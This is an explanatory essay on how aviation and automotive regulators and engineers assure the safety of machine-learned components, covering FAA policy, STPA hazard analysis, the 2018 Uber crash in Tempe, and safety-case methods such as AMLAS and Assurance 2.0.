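Even a tiny neural network cannot be tested exhaustively if its input comes from a camera. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) study a hypothetical level A system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centreline after touchdown. They had already applied their method to a level D example, but considered the consequences of failure too minor and the operating conditions too simple to test the method well.

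The network in the new example has about 2,300 parameters and estimates the aircraft's position and heading from a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels. Even at that size, with 256 levels of brightness per pixel, there are about 10³⁰⁸ possible images.

The developers trained the network on 179,327 simulated images of one runway in the morning, in the afternoon, under cloud and at night. Its squared error at night was still four to six times as high as in the other conditions. A version trained only on morning images had an error of 2.3 in the morning and 103 at night. The proposed system has three cameras, each with its own network, but nightfall would affect all three at once.

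Paul and colleagues think that existing standards may not be adequate for systems with machine-learned components, and they use Overarching Properties, a framework for explicit safety arguments. The FAA paid for the research, but the report does not represent FAA policy.

The Collins case is therefore good evidence that existing rules can cover a neural network when a conventional program could do the same job and failure matters little. It provides hardly any evidence for a system that guides landings using camera images, because that function is critical and no existing algorithm can supply the right answer for every image.

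### Six properties of the finished model

The FAA objects to the emphasis on process in the draft joint standard, ED-324 / ARP6983, and has described an alternative in meetings with industry. It wants applicants to address six properties, which Bezzecchi and colleagues list. The examples in the table are invented.

| Property | Meaning | Possible requirement for a cruise-level network |
|---|---|---|
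| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the data | Within 300 feet of the conventional algorithm on every example |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside the operational design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Never recommend an altitude above the aircraft's ceiling, even if an input is out of range |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error in use | An average error below 100 feet on new flights |
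| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | 95% confidence that the error on a new flight is below 500 feet |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes slightly | At most 100 feet for a change of 1 °C |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Examples for every combination of weight and temperature bands |

Applicants would turn each property into requirements for their own system, then show how the deployed system meets them.

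The FAA wants a neural network's errors and confidence expressed in numbers, which it does not ask for with conventional software. This is reasonable because reviewers cannot read a network, but it departs from software practice more than the FAA's general principle suggests. Although the FAA is the regulator most committed to existing methods, those methods never produced this kind of evidence.

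The American and European approaches also partly overlap. The FAA's list includes data completeness, which is a property of the data rather than the finished model, so the list covers part of the development process. EASA requires tests of the finished model too.

The definition of unintended behaviour may cause more trouble. The FAA's wording counts only outputs outside the operational design domain as unintended, so if the runway network misjudges a dark runway within its domain, that is an error to measure. Cofer counts a bad response to a new input between the training examples as unintended, even inside the domain. For a level A function, engineers using his definition would have to show that such behaviour is absent. Under the FAA's, they might only have to show that it is rare enough, but testing alone cannot show that at level A.

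### "An implementation choice"

Ford spoke on a panel at a business aviation convention in 2025. Jon Damush, who runs the avionics company uAvionix, said of machine learning, "It's an implementation choice." Ford agreed that engineers do not need to reinvent assurance, because they verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety. The pilot, Ford said, does not care whether the feature contains a neural network. Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air-taxi company Joby compared training a network to tuning a filter with data.

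The Aerospace Industries Association, the US manufacturers' trade body, takes the same position in *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation*. It asks regulators to judge the system rather than the model, and to set no higher safety requirements for learned systems than for conventional ones with the same risk.

Damush's phrase is accurate for the cruise-level network, because Collins chose between a network and an algorithm. It is less accurate for perception. Ford himself said that machine learning makes possible tasks "we couldn't model analytically", and those tasks can't be implemented any other way. Two of the three machine-learned functions in Joby's autonomy system are obstacle detection and terrain awareness. Durand also told the panel that developers must prove that their training data fully represent the weather, lighting and geometry the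 aircraft will meet, a requirement that doesn't apply to handwritten programs.

The trade association's demand for equal requirements is fair when applied to the permitted risk, but meeting the same risk limit can require different evidence. If reviewers cannot read the network, its developers have to supply other evidence in place of that review, and this extra work does not hold the network to a higher standard.

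Another panel that summer, with speakers from Collins, Joby, NASA and the autonomy company Merlin, concluded that AI systems are not inherently unsafe. But AIAA's *Myths Busted! AI Systems Are Not Inherently Unsafe* (2025) lists clear requirements and traceability among the panel's key points, and the FAA says machine learning breaks traceability.

### American policy in 2026

An issue paper covers one project, so the next applicant cannot simply rely on it. The FAA's roadmap set out how the agency would turn such papers into general policy. The agency planned to draft, by the end of 2024, a memo listing points to discuss and a policy statement asking applicants to disclose their use of AI early. Position papers on particular uses of machine learning, each based on several issue papers, were due in the first quarter of 2026, but the agency set no date for advisory circulars.

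The FAA appears not to have issued final policy on learned components by early December 2026. On 28 September, its *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts, though the page omits those whose comment period has closed. The FAA's parent department, the Department of Transportation, adopted an AI policy in July, but the policy covers only how the department's own staff use AI (DOT, 2026).

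A bill from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), drafted in February, would have the FAA create stable policy on subjects that issue papers commonly address. In August, Inman, Fischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* that the legislation had bipartisan support in both houses. The bill is aimed at electric air taxis and similar aircraft. It would help makers of learned components only if the FAA had written enough issue papers on those components to see a pattern.

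The FAA estimated in 2024 that, with focused research, regulators might agree in three to five years on methods for frozen models in highly critical functions.

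## Hazard analysis of the whole system

The Aerospace Industries Association asks regulators to judge the system rather than the model. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson makes the fullest argument for this, most recently in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026). She holds that safety emerges from how a system's parts interact, including the people who operate and manage it. Defenders of existing practice conclude that a learned component needs no separate safety theory. They say engineers should find the hazards of the whole system, derive constraints that rule them out, and design the system to enforce those constraints, whatever kinds of components it contains.

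Accidents in which no part failed are the main evidence for this view. The handbook by Leveson and Thomas (2018) describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software was meant to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected a landing. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody had put it in the software requirements, so the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Better sensors of the same kind or more careful coding would not have saved the spacecraft.

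A safe system can also contain an unreliable part. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI, beginning with her claim that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. One of its examples is a 2016 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing the highway and the Tesla's driver died. Dobbe says engineers could either make the vision system able to detect predictable events such as a crossing lorry, or restrict it to situations where its errors cannot create a hazard, which would work even if the vision system did not improve.

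### STPA on an emergency brake

Leveson's method of hazard analysis is called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) and has four steps. Take a car that brakes automatically for people ahead, using a learned detector that finds them in camera images. (The details are invented.)

Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent, such as injury, and the hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions around it. This car has two hazards: being too close to a person to stop in time, and slowing sharply without need in front of other traffic. "Detector error" is a cause, so it should be left off the list. Leveson and Thomas warn that listing causes this early makes analysts overlook others. Analysts then reverse each hazard to get a constraint. For example, the car must always be able to stop before it reaches a person in its path.

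The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, and with what feedback. Here the braking software controls the car's speed using a process model, its current picture of the situation, such as one person 30 metres ahead walking left. The wheel-speed sensors and the detector supply that picture, so a detector error makes the software act on a false one.

Analysts then check each command in the diagram for four ways it could be unsafe, and in the last step they look for the causes. The table shows one cause for each kind of unsafe action, with a constraint that would deal with it.

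| Kind of unsafe control action | Example | Possible cause | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | No braking for a person in the car's path | The software brakes only for pedestrians, and the detector reports a bicycle | Brake for any detected object in the path, whatever its label |
| The controller gives the command when it is unsafe | Hard braking for a shadow, with a lorry close behind | A single false detection triggers the brakes | Require detections in three successive images before braking hard |
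| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Braking begins when the car can no longer stop | The software waits for the detector to settle on a label | Begin to slow down while the label is uncertain |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The brakes release while the person is still in front | The detector loses the person for a few images | Keep braking until the car stops or the path has been clear for one second |

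All four constraints apply to conventional software, and engineers can implement them without understanding the network. Analysts also have to consider commands that the software gives correctly but the car does not carry out, for instance because the road is icy. Leveson and Thomas insist that analysts include an unsafe action even when there is a safeguard against it, such as an attentive driver, because the safeguard may not work.

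The analysis can also produce a requirement for the detector. Suppose the computer and brakes take half a second to respond, and the car then brakes at 7 m/s². At 50 km/h, the car travels 7 metres before it starts braking and another 14 metres before it stops, so the detector must report a person at least 21 metres away. At 30 km/h, about 9 metres is enough, and a person at that distance appears more than twice as tall in the image. Designers can therefore make the detector's task much easier by having the car drive more slowly where people are likely to step into the road.

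### The crash in Tempe

The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows that safety can depend heavily on the design of the system around a detector. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the automated driving system did as the car approached Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Response |
|---|---|---|
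| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | None; the system predicts that the object will stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | None; the same two predictions |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | The system recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
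| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and the system plans to slow down gradually |

The car hit her at 39 mph. According to Ladkin, it braked just before the collision, but the NTSB could not determine whether even the gradual slowdown had begun before the operator took the wheel.

The classifier was presumably a learned component, although the NTSB does not identify which parts were learned. It never recognised a pedestrian. But several rules that people had chosen made this error much more dangerous:

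- Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where the object had been. A woman walking steadily across the road became a series of new objects, most of them apparently standing still.
- The software did not expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and their operators reported occasionally meeting people who did.
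- In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for a second in case of a false alarm, without alerting the operator.
- It did not brake hard if it could no longer avoid the collision within its limits of 7 m/s² for deceleration and 5 m/s³ for how fast deceleration could build up.

The rule that discarded Herzberg's earlier positions probably did more harm than the one that suppressed braking for a second. By a rough calculation, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 44 mph within its braking limits, so it had to start braking a little over two seconds before impact. It still had time when the system first classified Herzberg as a bicycle. Software that had kept her earlier positions could have calculated that she was moving towards the car's lane, however it classified her. With 1.2 seconds left, immediate braking within the same limits would have reduced the impact speed only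 to about 35 mph.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency brake. The companies' stated reasons were that their radars used the same frequencies and that the brake module could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its brake avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the others. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but when the British organisation Thatcham Research recreated the scene on a test track, the car also either stopped in time or slowed considerably. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's brake on, so the conflict had been solvable.

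That left the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She had spent a third of the driving time looking down, and her supervisors rarely checked the recordings from the camera facing her. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. It also noted that people are very bad at monitoring automation that seldom fails. Dobbe uses the crash to illustrate Leveson's lesson that operator error is a product of the operator's environment.

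The crash also fits another of her lessons, that systems tend to drift towards higher risk. About five months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one because a new tablet made it easier to record events. Each change had a practical reason, but together they left a distracted person as the only protection against a known weakness in the software. Leveson and Thomas's rule about safeguards would have required analysing the missing brake command as if the operator might not react.

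Uber told investigators that its later software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before impact, as Fortune (2019) reported. Uber had changed how the software tracks, predicts and brakes, and the company knew which crash it had to avoid, so this result does not show how much of the improvement came from better design rather than better recognition. Uber's earlier record is not good evidence about recognition either, because in 33 of the 37 previous incidents another vehicle had hit the Uber car.

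The crash is strong evidence that a better system could have operated safely on that road with the same classifier, but most of the missing protection would have come from a human operator or Volvo's pedestrian detection. A fully driverless car has no operator to fall back on.

### When a conventional monitor can help

Engineers can contain a learned component with a monitor, a separate conventional program that checks the component's output and overrides it when necessary. They can verify the monitor with established methods. An error by the learned component then causes harm only if the monitor fails to catch it.

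The monitor needs a rule that separates dangerous outputs from harmless ones, its own source of information, and something safe to do when it intervenes. A monitor for the cruise-level network from Collins meets all three conditions for one kind of error, recommending an altitude above the aircraft's ceiling. A few lines of code can compare the recommended altitude with the ceiling and withhold the recommendation if it is too high. An insulin pump controlled by a learned program is harder to monitor. A monitor can refuse any dose above a fixed maximum, but a smaller dose may still be dangerous for a patient whose blood sugar is already low. To catch that, the monitor needs a reliable glucose reading and a rule for how much insulin is safe at each glucose level.

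How hard it is to monitor the emergency brake depends on the hazard. A simple program can limit unnecessary braking, for example by ending it after a second unless the radar also shows an obstacle. Guarding against a missed pedestrian is much harder, because the monitor has to detect the person itself. If it braked for every radar echo from the road ahead, it would also brake for metal signs, like the system in ISO's motorway example. To tell signs from people, it would need much of the perception it is supposed to check.

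Volvo's brake had this problem too. It used a camera and radar to detect pedestrians and cyclists, and the NTSB does not say whether any of that detection was learned. The Tempe investigation therefore supports adding a second layer of protection, but not necessarily one without learned components. Adding that layer also took design work, because Uber had to change its radar before the two systems could run together.

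Monitors that check whether the car is within its operational design domain have the same weakness. In an example from the National Academies, a car may drive itself only on motorways, in daylight and in good weather. Satellite positioning can show which road the car is on, but the car needs computer vision to check for fog. If that vision system is learned, it will sometimes fail to detect fog, and the pedestrian detector is least reliable in fog.

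The National Academies are also doubtful about detectors for unfamiliar objects. A network learns only the features that help with its training task. If a new kind of object differs from familiar ones in some other feature, the network may represent it as a familiar one, and the detector will miss it. Engineers who test the detector also have to assume that their unfamiliar test objects resemble those on the road, and they cannot check this before the system is in use.

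### From a constraint to evidence

Hazard analysis established that the detector must report a person at least 21 metres away. Engineers need test statistics to show that it does, because they cannot review a network the way they can review the speed limiter's code.

System design can reduce how much the detector has to achieve, by slowing the car or adding a radar, but somebody still has to find out whether the detector meets the remaining requirement. This is the main gap in the claim that learned components need no special theory. At 30 km/h, a design is probably unacceptable if the detector misses one person in 100 at 9 metres but may be fine if it misses one in a million, and the control diagram is the same in both cases.

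Leveson's view of risk makes this gap harder to close. She defines risk by how well the controls enforce the safety constraints, not by the probability and severity of failures. That is sensible for the Mars lander, where the probability of sensor failure would not have revealed the hazard. But the strength of a control that relies on a learned detector depends on how often the detector is wrong. Dobbe also prefers safety conditions to low probabilities, and suggests that formulating constraints can show when not to use AI. This is consistent, because engineers who cannot show that the detector meets its constraint should not depend on it, but it would also rule out many of the products that started the dispute.

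Finding every cause of a machine-learned component's failures is also difficult. Once engineers knew that the lander's legs produced false signals, they could have added a requirement to ignore them. A detector may miss a pedestrian because of a low sun, a surfboard or an unusual coat, and nobody can list all the causes. Analysts can still write "the detector misses the person" and design protection against it without knowing why it happens. But they need to know the causes to judge whether that protection will fail at the same time as the detector. Darkness, for example, affects both a camera and a human driver but may not affect a radar.

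The National Academies accept much of the systems argument but not its conclusion. They expect learned perception to remain imperfect and want the rest of the system to allow for that. For example, if a car cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, it should slow down and approach until it can. This requires each learned component to give an accurate estimate of its uncertainty, so that detections made with 99% confidence are correct 99% of the time. Designers can then choose an accuracy target by weighing the cost of more training data against the cost of handling errors elsewhere in the system.

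Yet the same report finds that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, because training gives up accuracy on rare cases to gain it on common ones. It calls for changes to the V-model, starting with a catalogue of driving scenarios, each with its own accuracy target and data requirements. Teams would aim for lower error rates in scenarios where errors do more harm, and a separate team would collect the data for verification. These measures extend hazard analysis into training, a step that conventional parts never required. They also depend on someone identifying each scenario in advance.

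*The Safety of Autonomy* similarly argues that existing safety processes still apply to autonomous systems, but that engineers must supplement them, especially where perception and decisions are learned.

### What studies of learned systems had to add

Many researchers have tried STPA on systems with learned parts. Qi, Dong and colleagues reviewed 31 papers that did so, most often for autonomous vehicles, in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). They report that 17 modified the method. These changes mostly combined STPA with other safety techniques or extended it to security and privacy, so they are weak evidence that learning itself requires a new method.

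However, Qi and colleagues found that only two of the 31 papers modelled the development process as well as the system in operation, and none examined the inside of the learned model. They think analysing operation is normally enough for conventional parts. But the root cause of a learned component's error may lie in the data or the training, and an analysis of the moving car will not find it there.

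DeepSTPA extends STPA with control loops for preparing data, training, evaluation and deployment. Analysts can then treat a developer's failure to supply images taken at night as a missing command, like a missing brake command. This is a natural use of Leveson's ideas, since her control structures already include development and management. DeepSTPA also divides the network into its layers. This is less convincing, because analysts can call a layer's output unsafe only if they know what it should be, and nobody has specified that.

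The researchers compared DeepSTPA with an earlier STPA of an emergency brake, using a version in which a network learns by trial and error when to brake. Their diagram contained more control actions, so they reason that analysts may find more unsafe ones. The comparison does not show that using the new diagram would prevent more accidents.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, analysed three different systems: a linear regression that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a learned controller for insulin injections, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They drew nine control diagrams and found that the steps of STPA "readily apply", with a few adaptations. For example, they widened the list of losses to include privacy and creativity, and wrote a guideline for analysts with no training in system safety. In all three cases, one cause was the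 lack of a feedback loop between the teams responsible for different parts of development. In some cases, developers had no way to report problems to the group that had collected their training data.

Rismani and colleagues also found limits to the method. Analysts draw a system's boundary around the things that its designers can control. Developers control the data and the type of model, but not what the model learns, which made it difficult to draw a boundary around the model itself. For the sepsis warning, they rightly listed a model that does not meet its accuracy requirements as a hazard, but listing it does not explain how to show that the model meets them. One researcher carried out the three analyses and colleagues reviewed them, but nobody applied another method to the same systems for comparison. The study is therefore good evidence that STPA can be used on learned systems, but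 it gives little evidence of how many hazards STPA misses.

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models may not have done a structured hazard analysis. Mylius (2025) notes in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that these companies have all published safety frameworks, but none describes such an analysis in detail.

### Leveson's own paradigm change

Anyone who cites Leveson in defence of existing practice has to address her call for a "paradigm change". She argues that most safety tools are 50 to 70 years old and rest on the assumption that accidents come from failing components. Computers undermined that assumption from the 1970s onwards. Conventional software causes accidents mainly when it does what its developers intended and that turns out to be unsafe. Leveson wants engineers to treat safety as a control problem, with component failure as one cause of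 accidents among many, and she thinks certification has to change as well.

She mentions AI only to predict that it will make human operators' work harder, since they already have to supervise automation they do not fully understand. In her account, ordinary software had already made the established methods inadequate, so learned components would be a further reason to replace them but would not need a paradigm of their own. Her account therefore does not fully support either side.

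The evidence for STPA is still limited. Leveson and Thomas state that it found every accident scenario that older methods found, and many more. But Leveson now concedes that few comparisons with HAZOP, the usual method in the process industry, have been scientific. She considers the best one to be a study of a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, an experienced HAZOP team had produced 436 recommendations but missed a requirement for a valve that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. Her description mentions no machine-learned components in the plant, so even a clear win for STPA there would not help solve the problem of the detector.

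Her criticism of assurance applies directly to learned components. Engineers often analyse safety only after most of the design is finished, when major changes are so expensive that everyone hopes not to find a serious problem. A company is in the same position if it spends years training a detector before asking what the car needs from it.

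## Assurance by explicit argument

Engineers use hazard analysis to determine what a car needs from its detector, and tests to measure how often the detector provides it. Someone must still decide whether the results justify putting the car on the road. Under most existing standards, developers settle this by completing a prescribed list of activities. The people who wrote the list had reasons to think those activities make software safe, but developers can comply without stating the reasons.

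Some specialists think the choice between following such a list and arguing openly from evidence to a claim matters more than whether a component is learned. The list works for a speed limiter because the unstated reasons behind it hold for handwritten code. Several of those reasons fail for a neural network, so its developers have to supply their own. Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019) apply this reasoning to autonomous vehicles in *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance*. They think that while validated standards are lacking, developers can hardly rely on standards alone and should argue directly that the vehicle behaves as it should.

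### A safety case for a stop-sign detector

A safety case has four main ingredients:

- A claim is a statement about a property of the system or one of its parts, such as "the detector finds stop signs in time".
- Evidence is the material that supports a claim, such as test results, design documents or service records.
- An argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim.
- A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the reasoning. Engineers must refute it or accept it as a remaining risk.

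Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, use a stop-sign detector as their example. It must detect any stop sign on the car's planned path, in the right place, in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of the sign. The table sketches a case for the claim that a car can rely on this detector on British roads. (The support and the defeaters are invented.)

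| Claim | Support | Defeater | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. A detector that meets the requirement lets the car stop in time | At 72 km/h, with half a second's delay and gentle braking at 3 m/s², the car stops in about 77 metres | The missed frames may all show the same few signs | Add a limit on signs missed in every frame |
| B. The detector meets the requirement on the test images | It finds the sign in 97% of frames | Labellers may have overlooked the same signs as the detector | A second team relabels a sample |
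| C. The test images cover every listed condition | A count of images for each combination | Some of the heavy rain is synthetic | Compare results on real and synthetic rain |
| D. The list includes every condition that matters | Experts drew it up | There may be a condition that none of them thought of | None |

The first defeater improves the design because it exposes a weakness in the requirement itself. Supporting Claim C takes a lot of work but is feasible. Paterson and colleagues list six conditions (rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs), each with three or four degrees, which makes 1,728 combinations. For one combination, about 60 independent images without a miss would support the 95% figure with 95% confidence, so covering all the combinations would take roughly 100,000.

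The engineers lack sufficient evidence for claim D. They have expert opinion and perhaps some months of driving without surprises, but neither can show that the list is complete. They can limit where the car drives, add a monitor for unfamiliar scenes, or accept the uncertainty as a remaining risk. Following a prescribed set of activities instead would leave the same gap in the evidence, but might not require them to write it down.

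### The six stages of AMLAS

The stop-sign example comes from AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method developed at the University of York. AMLAS provides a template argument for each of its six stages, and developers fill in the blanks with their own claims and evidence.

| Stage | In the stop-sign example | Compared with ordinary safety cases |
|---|---|---|
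| 1. Scope | Derive limits on missed signs, false detections (under 1% per frame) and errors in position (1.2 metres) from the car's hazards | The same |
| 2. Requirements | Translate the limits into a score that machine-learning engineers use, and list the conditions in which it must hold | Familiar step, new measures |
| 3. Data | Set requirements for the data's relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness, then collect separate sets for development, internal testing and verification | New |
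| 4. Learning | Choose and train a network, and record the reason for each decision | Familiar records, new decisions |
| 5. Verification | Test independently of the developers, on images they have not used | Familiar principle, new methods |
| 6. Deployment | Repeat the tests on the car's computer and monitor whether the assumptions still hold | Mostly the same |

Paterson and colleagues say that established methods for conventional components do not apply to learned ones, which need "new, dedicated methodologies". Their own method is less radical than this claim. Its notation and reusable templates come from existing safety-case practice, and its first and last stages would also suit a conventional component such as a speed limiter. The new material is in the middle stages, mainly in the arguments about data and training.

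The translation in stage 2 shows why these arguments need scrutiny. Paterson and colleagues require a mean average precision of at least 0.90. For a single kind of sign, this score is the area under a curve that plots precision (the share of reported signs that are real) against recall (the share of real signs that the detector reports). Suppose a detector finds 90% of stop signs with no false alarms and never finds the rest. It scores 0.90 and passes, but falls short of the original requirement of 95%. Developers could catch this problem under AMLAS because they must argue separately that the score captures the original limits, and that argument would fail for this threshold.

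The data raise a different kind of doubt. In the example, the images come from Germany, so the developers remove those with signs that British roads do not have. But Germans drive on the right, so their stop signs normally stand on the opposite side of the road from British ones. A reviewer has to know something about roads to raise this defeater, whereas anyone can check whether a team has completed a checklist item. This reliance on skilled reviewers is a drawback of explicit argument, and regulators would need many more of them.

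For verification, Paterson and colleagues suggest increasing simulated fog until the score drops below 0.90, then arguing that real fog will not be that thick. They also suggest proving that fog below a given level cannot change the network's answer on any image in the verification set. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that such proofs give much confidence, since nobody can list all future images and the size of the permitted change is somewhat arbitrary. They also analysed the code of YOLO, the open-source vision software used in the stop-sign example, and found places where a program could load wrong but plausible weights without detecting the error. These are ordinary software problems, so the old methods for checking code still belong in the assurance case.

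Developers have used AMLAS for a wildfire alert system, a pedestrian emergency brake and a program that recommends treatment for sepsis. Clinical use of a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer revealed a hazard that the original analysis had missed. The system could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. These projects show that people can apply the method, but not that it makes products safer. Paterson and colleagues leave open how to define precise safety measures for learned components and how to justify the four data properties from a safety perspective.

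The templates also depend on the type of learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts them to components that learn by trial and error. These components have no fixed dataset to assess, so the developers write plans for training, testing and verification instead.

### UL 4600 and the missing threshold

UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the third edition of UL 4600, requires a safety case for vehicles that operate without human supervision but doesn't dictate its content. "We're standardizing the safety case," its lead technical contributor, Phil Koopman, said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. A manufacturer may use any sensors and any kind of software, learned or not, but UL expects a credible argument that the vehicle will detect and classify the objects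 that matter. UL also requires some specific activities and documents, such as a hazard log.

The UL standard also contains lists of prompts, which are topics developers have to consider so that they don't overlook common problems. UL does not regard the lists as exhaustive, and describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case, so a manufacturer can meet them all and still not know whether its evidence is enough.

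Nobody else has supplied that threshold. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), written for NASA, lists the evidence relevant to learned components in aircraft, from data requirements to tests of the installed model. It leaves how much evidence is sufficient at each level of criticality to a later revision.

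Defenders of safety cases can reply that existing lists of required activities have no proven threshold either, since nobody can say how much risk the level A activities remove. That is fair, but with a list a company at least knows when it has finished. Under an argument-based standard, two competent reviewers may disagree about the same case, and the company may learn only after years of work whether its own reviewer will accept it.

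### The Overarching Properties

Aviation has its own version of this approach. In December 2015, the FAA invited specialists to a workshop on reducing the existing objectives for software, hardware and systems to a small set. They and their successors arrived at three Overarching Properties, which apply to any product:

- **Intent:** the written description of what the product should do is "correct and complete with respect to the desired behavior". For the speed limiter, it has to include the pedal override.
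- **Correctness:** the product does what the description requires, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the description does not call for has no unacceptable impact. A forgotten test mode that could cut the engine would violate this.

Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, call the properties "a novel expression of well-established principles". Their position is close to that of the defenders of existing practice, although the properties would let a developer replace many of the existing methods.

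According to Holloway's *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (2019), the specialists spent most of 2017 and 2018 developing a list of criteria for judging whether a product has the properties. Case studies then exposed deficiencies in the criteria, and the group turned to explicit arguments. This is some of the best evidence that a general list is hard to write, at least at this level of abstraction. Holloway also concedes that the group has assumed, but not conclusively shown, that the three properties are sufficient for approval.

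Researchers have tried the properties on several learned components. For a neural network that monitors a battery's health, they could establish Innocuity but could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness, because they could not show that the data were representative. Daw and Holloway rightly count this as a success in finding gaps, but an applicant in that position would still have no approval.

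### The runway-alignment study

In the FAA-funded study, Paul and colleagues apply explicit argument to a harder case, a hypothetical level A system that keeps a landed aircraft on the runway's centreline. They use arguments only for the neural network and assume that existing standards can cover the conventional parts. They extend Intent to the training data, which partly serve as requirements. For Correctness, they want both the trained and the installed network tested on data that the developers have not seen.

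Innocuity caused the most trouble, because nobody can identify the parts of a network that no requirement calls for. Paul and colleagues look for harmful behaviour instead. Engineers list every way the network could contribute to an unsafe condition, then show that a requirement deals with each one. The list includes wrong answers to ordinary images, even though developers expect every network to give some.

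The network cannot detect such an error itself, so the flight management system compares the outputs of the three cameras' networks and must report a failure if all three disagree for ten cycles in a row. This helps when the networks make different errors, but not if nightfall causes the same error in all of them.

An announcement doesn't steer the aircraft either, and the study's hazard assessment rates loss of steering as catastrophic, just like incorrect steering. In the version without a pilot to take over, the system would replace one catastrophic condition with another unless something else could steer.

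The argument also has a gap under Intent. The network has to estimate both the aircraft's angle to the centreline and its distance from it, but the system requirement covers only the angle and sets no limit on the error. Paul and colleagues offer their requirements as illustrations, so the gap is not a serious fault. But an outsider can find such gaps because the argument is written out, which is much of what advocates of this approach promise.

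Paul and colleagues call the results promising. They adapted the argument to a critical function but did not assemble the evidence for its premises. They do not know how to define an abnormal image for the filter in front of the network, how to assign the network a failure probability, or how to test efficiently whether data are representative. They also acknowledge that it is hard to prove that engineers have identified every failure condition. Their argument for Innocuity depends on a complete list of these conditions, so it is incomplete at the same point as the argument in the stop-sign case.

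### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby have worked on safety cases for decades and think people often trust such cases too much. They name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards. An engineer whose job is to argue that a detector is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. Their stricter method, Assurance 2.0, has several rules to counter this tendency.

Lower claims should together imply the claim above them. The stop-sign case breaks this rule because even if claims A to D are all true, the detector may fail too often on roads with much more fog than the test set. The case also needs a claim that the tests and the road have a similar mix of conditions.

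Engineers should also ask how much a piece of evidence changes their belief, and whether it would support the opposite claim equally well. Suppose a reviewer gives a detector an even chance of coping with fog. A detector that copes passes a clear-weather test 99% of the time, and one that does not cope passes it 98% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a pass raises the probability that it copes to

0.99 × 0.5 / (0.99 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.5) ≈ 0.503

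If the test uses foggy images, and a detector that cannot cope with fog passes only 5% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the detector can cope to about 0.95. These figures are invented. The first test may look impressive in a report, but it provides almost no evidence about performance in fog.

Defeaters stay on record after engineers have refuted them, so later reviewers can see which doubts others have already considered. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend counter-cases, which argue for the opposite conclusion. These practices make bias easier to detect, but a company that writes its own defeaters may choose weak ones, so independent reviewers with time and expertise are still necessary.

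Under the most demanding rule, engineers should accept a conclusion only if they can't think of new information that would change their minds. Claim D can't meet this rule, because anyone can imagine another unlisted condition. Engineers would have to openly accept the doubt as a residual risk, and someone with authority would have to agree.

### Where AI assurance may go wrong

Bloomfield and Rushby see three ways AI assurance can fail: it may address the wrong risks, use techniques too weak for them, or not communicate its claims to the public and others who need them. They write mainly about general-purpose models, but much of the analysis applies to a pedestrian detector.

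Bloomfield and Rushby describe the engineering of critical systems in eight steps: describe the environment, state what the system must do, analyse hazards, set safety requirements, check that those requirements deal with the hazards, specify how the system will work, build and verify it, and make the overall case. Machine learning mainly disrupts specification and verification, because engineers lack strong knowledge of how a learned component works. They want AI developers to adopt the other steps in full, and complain that much of the discussion concerns the general quality of AI software rather than particular uses and their hazards.

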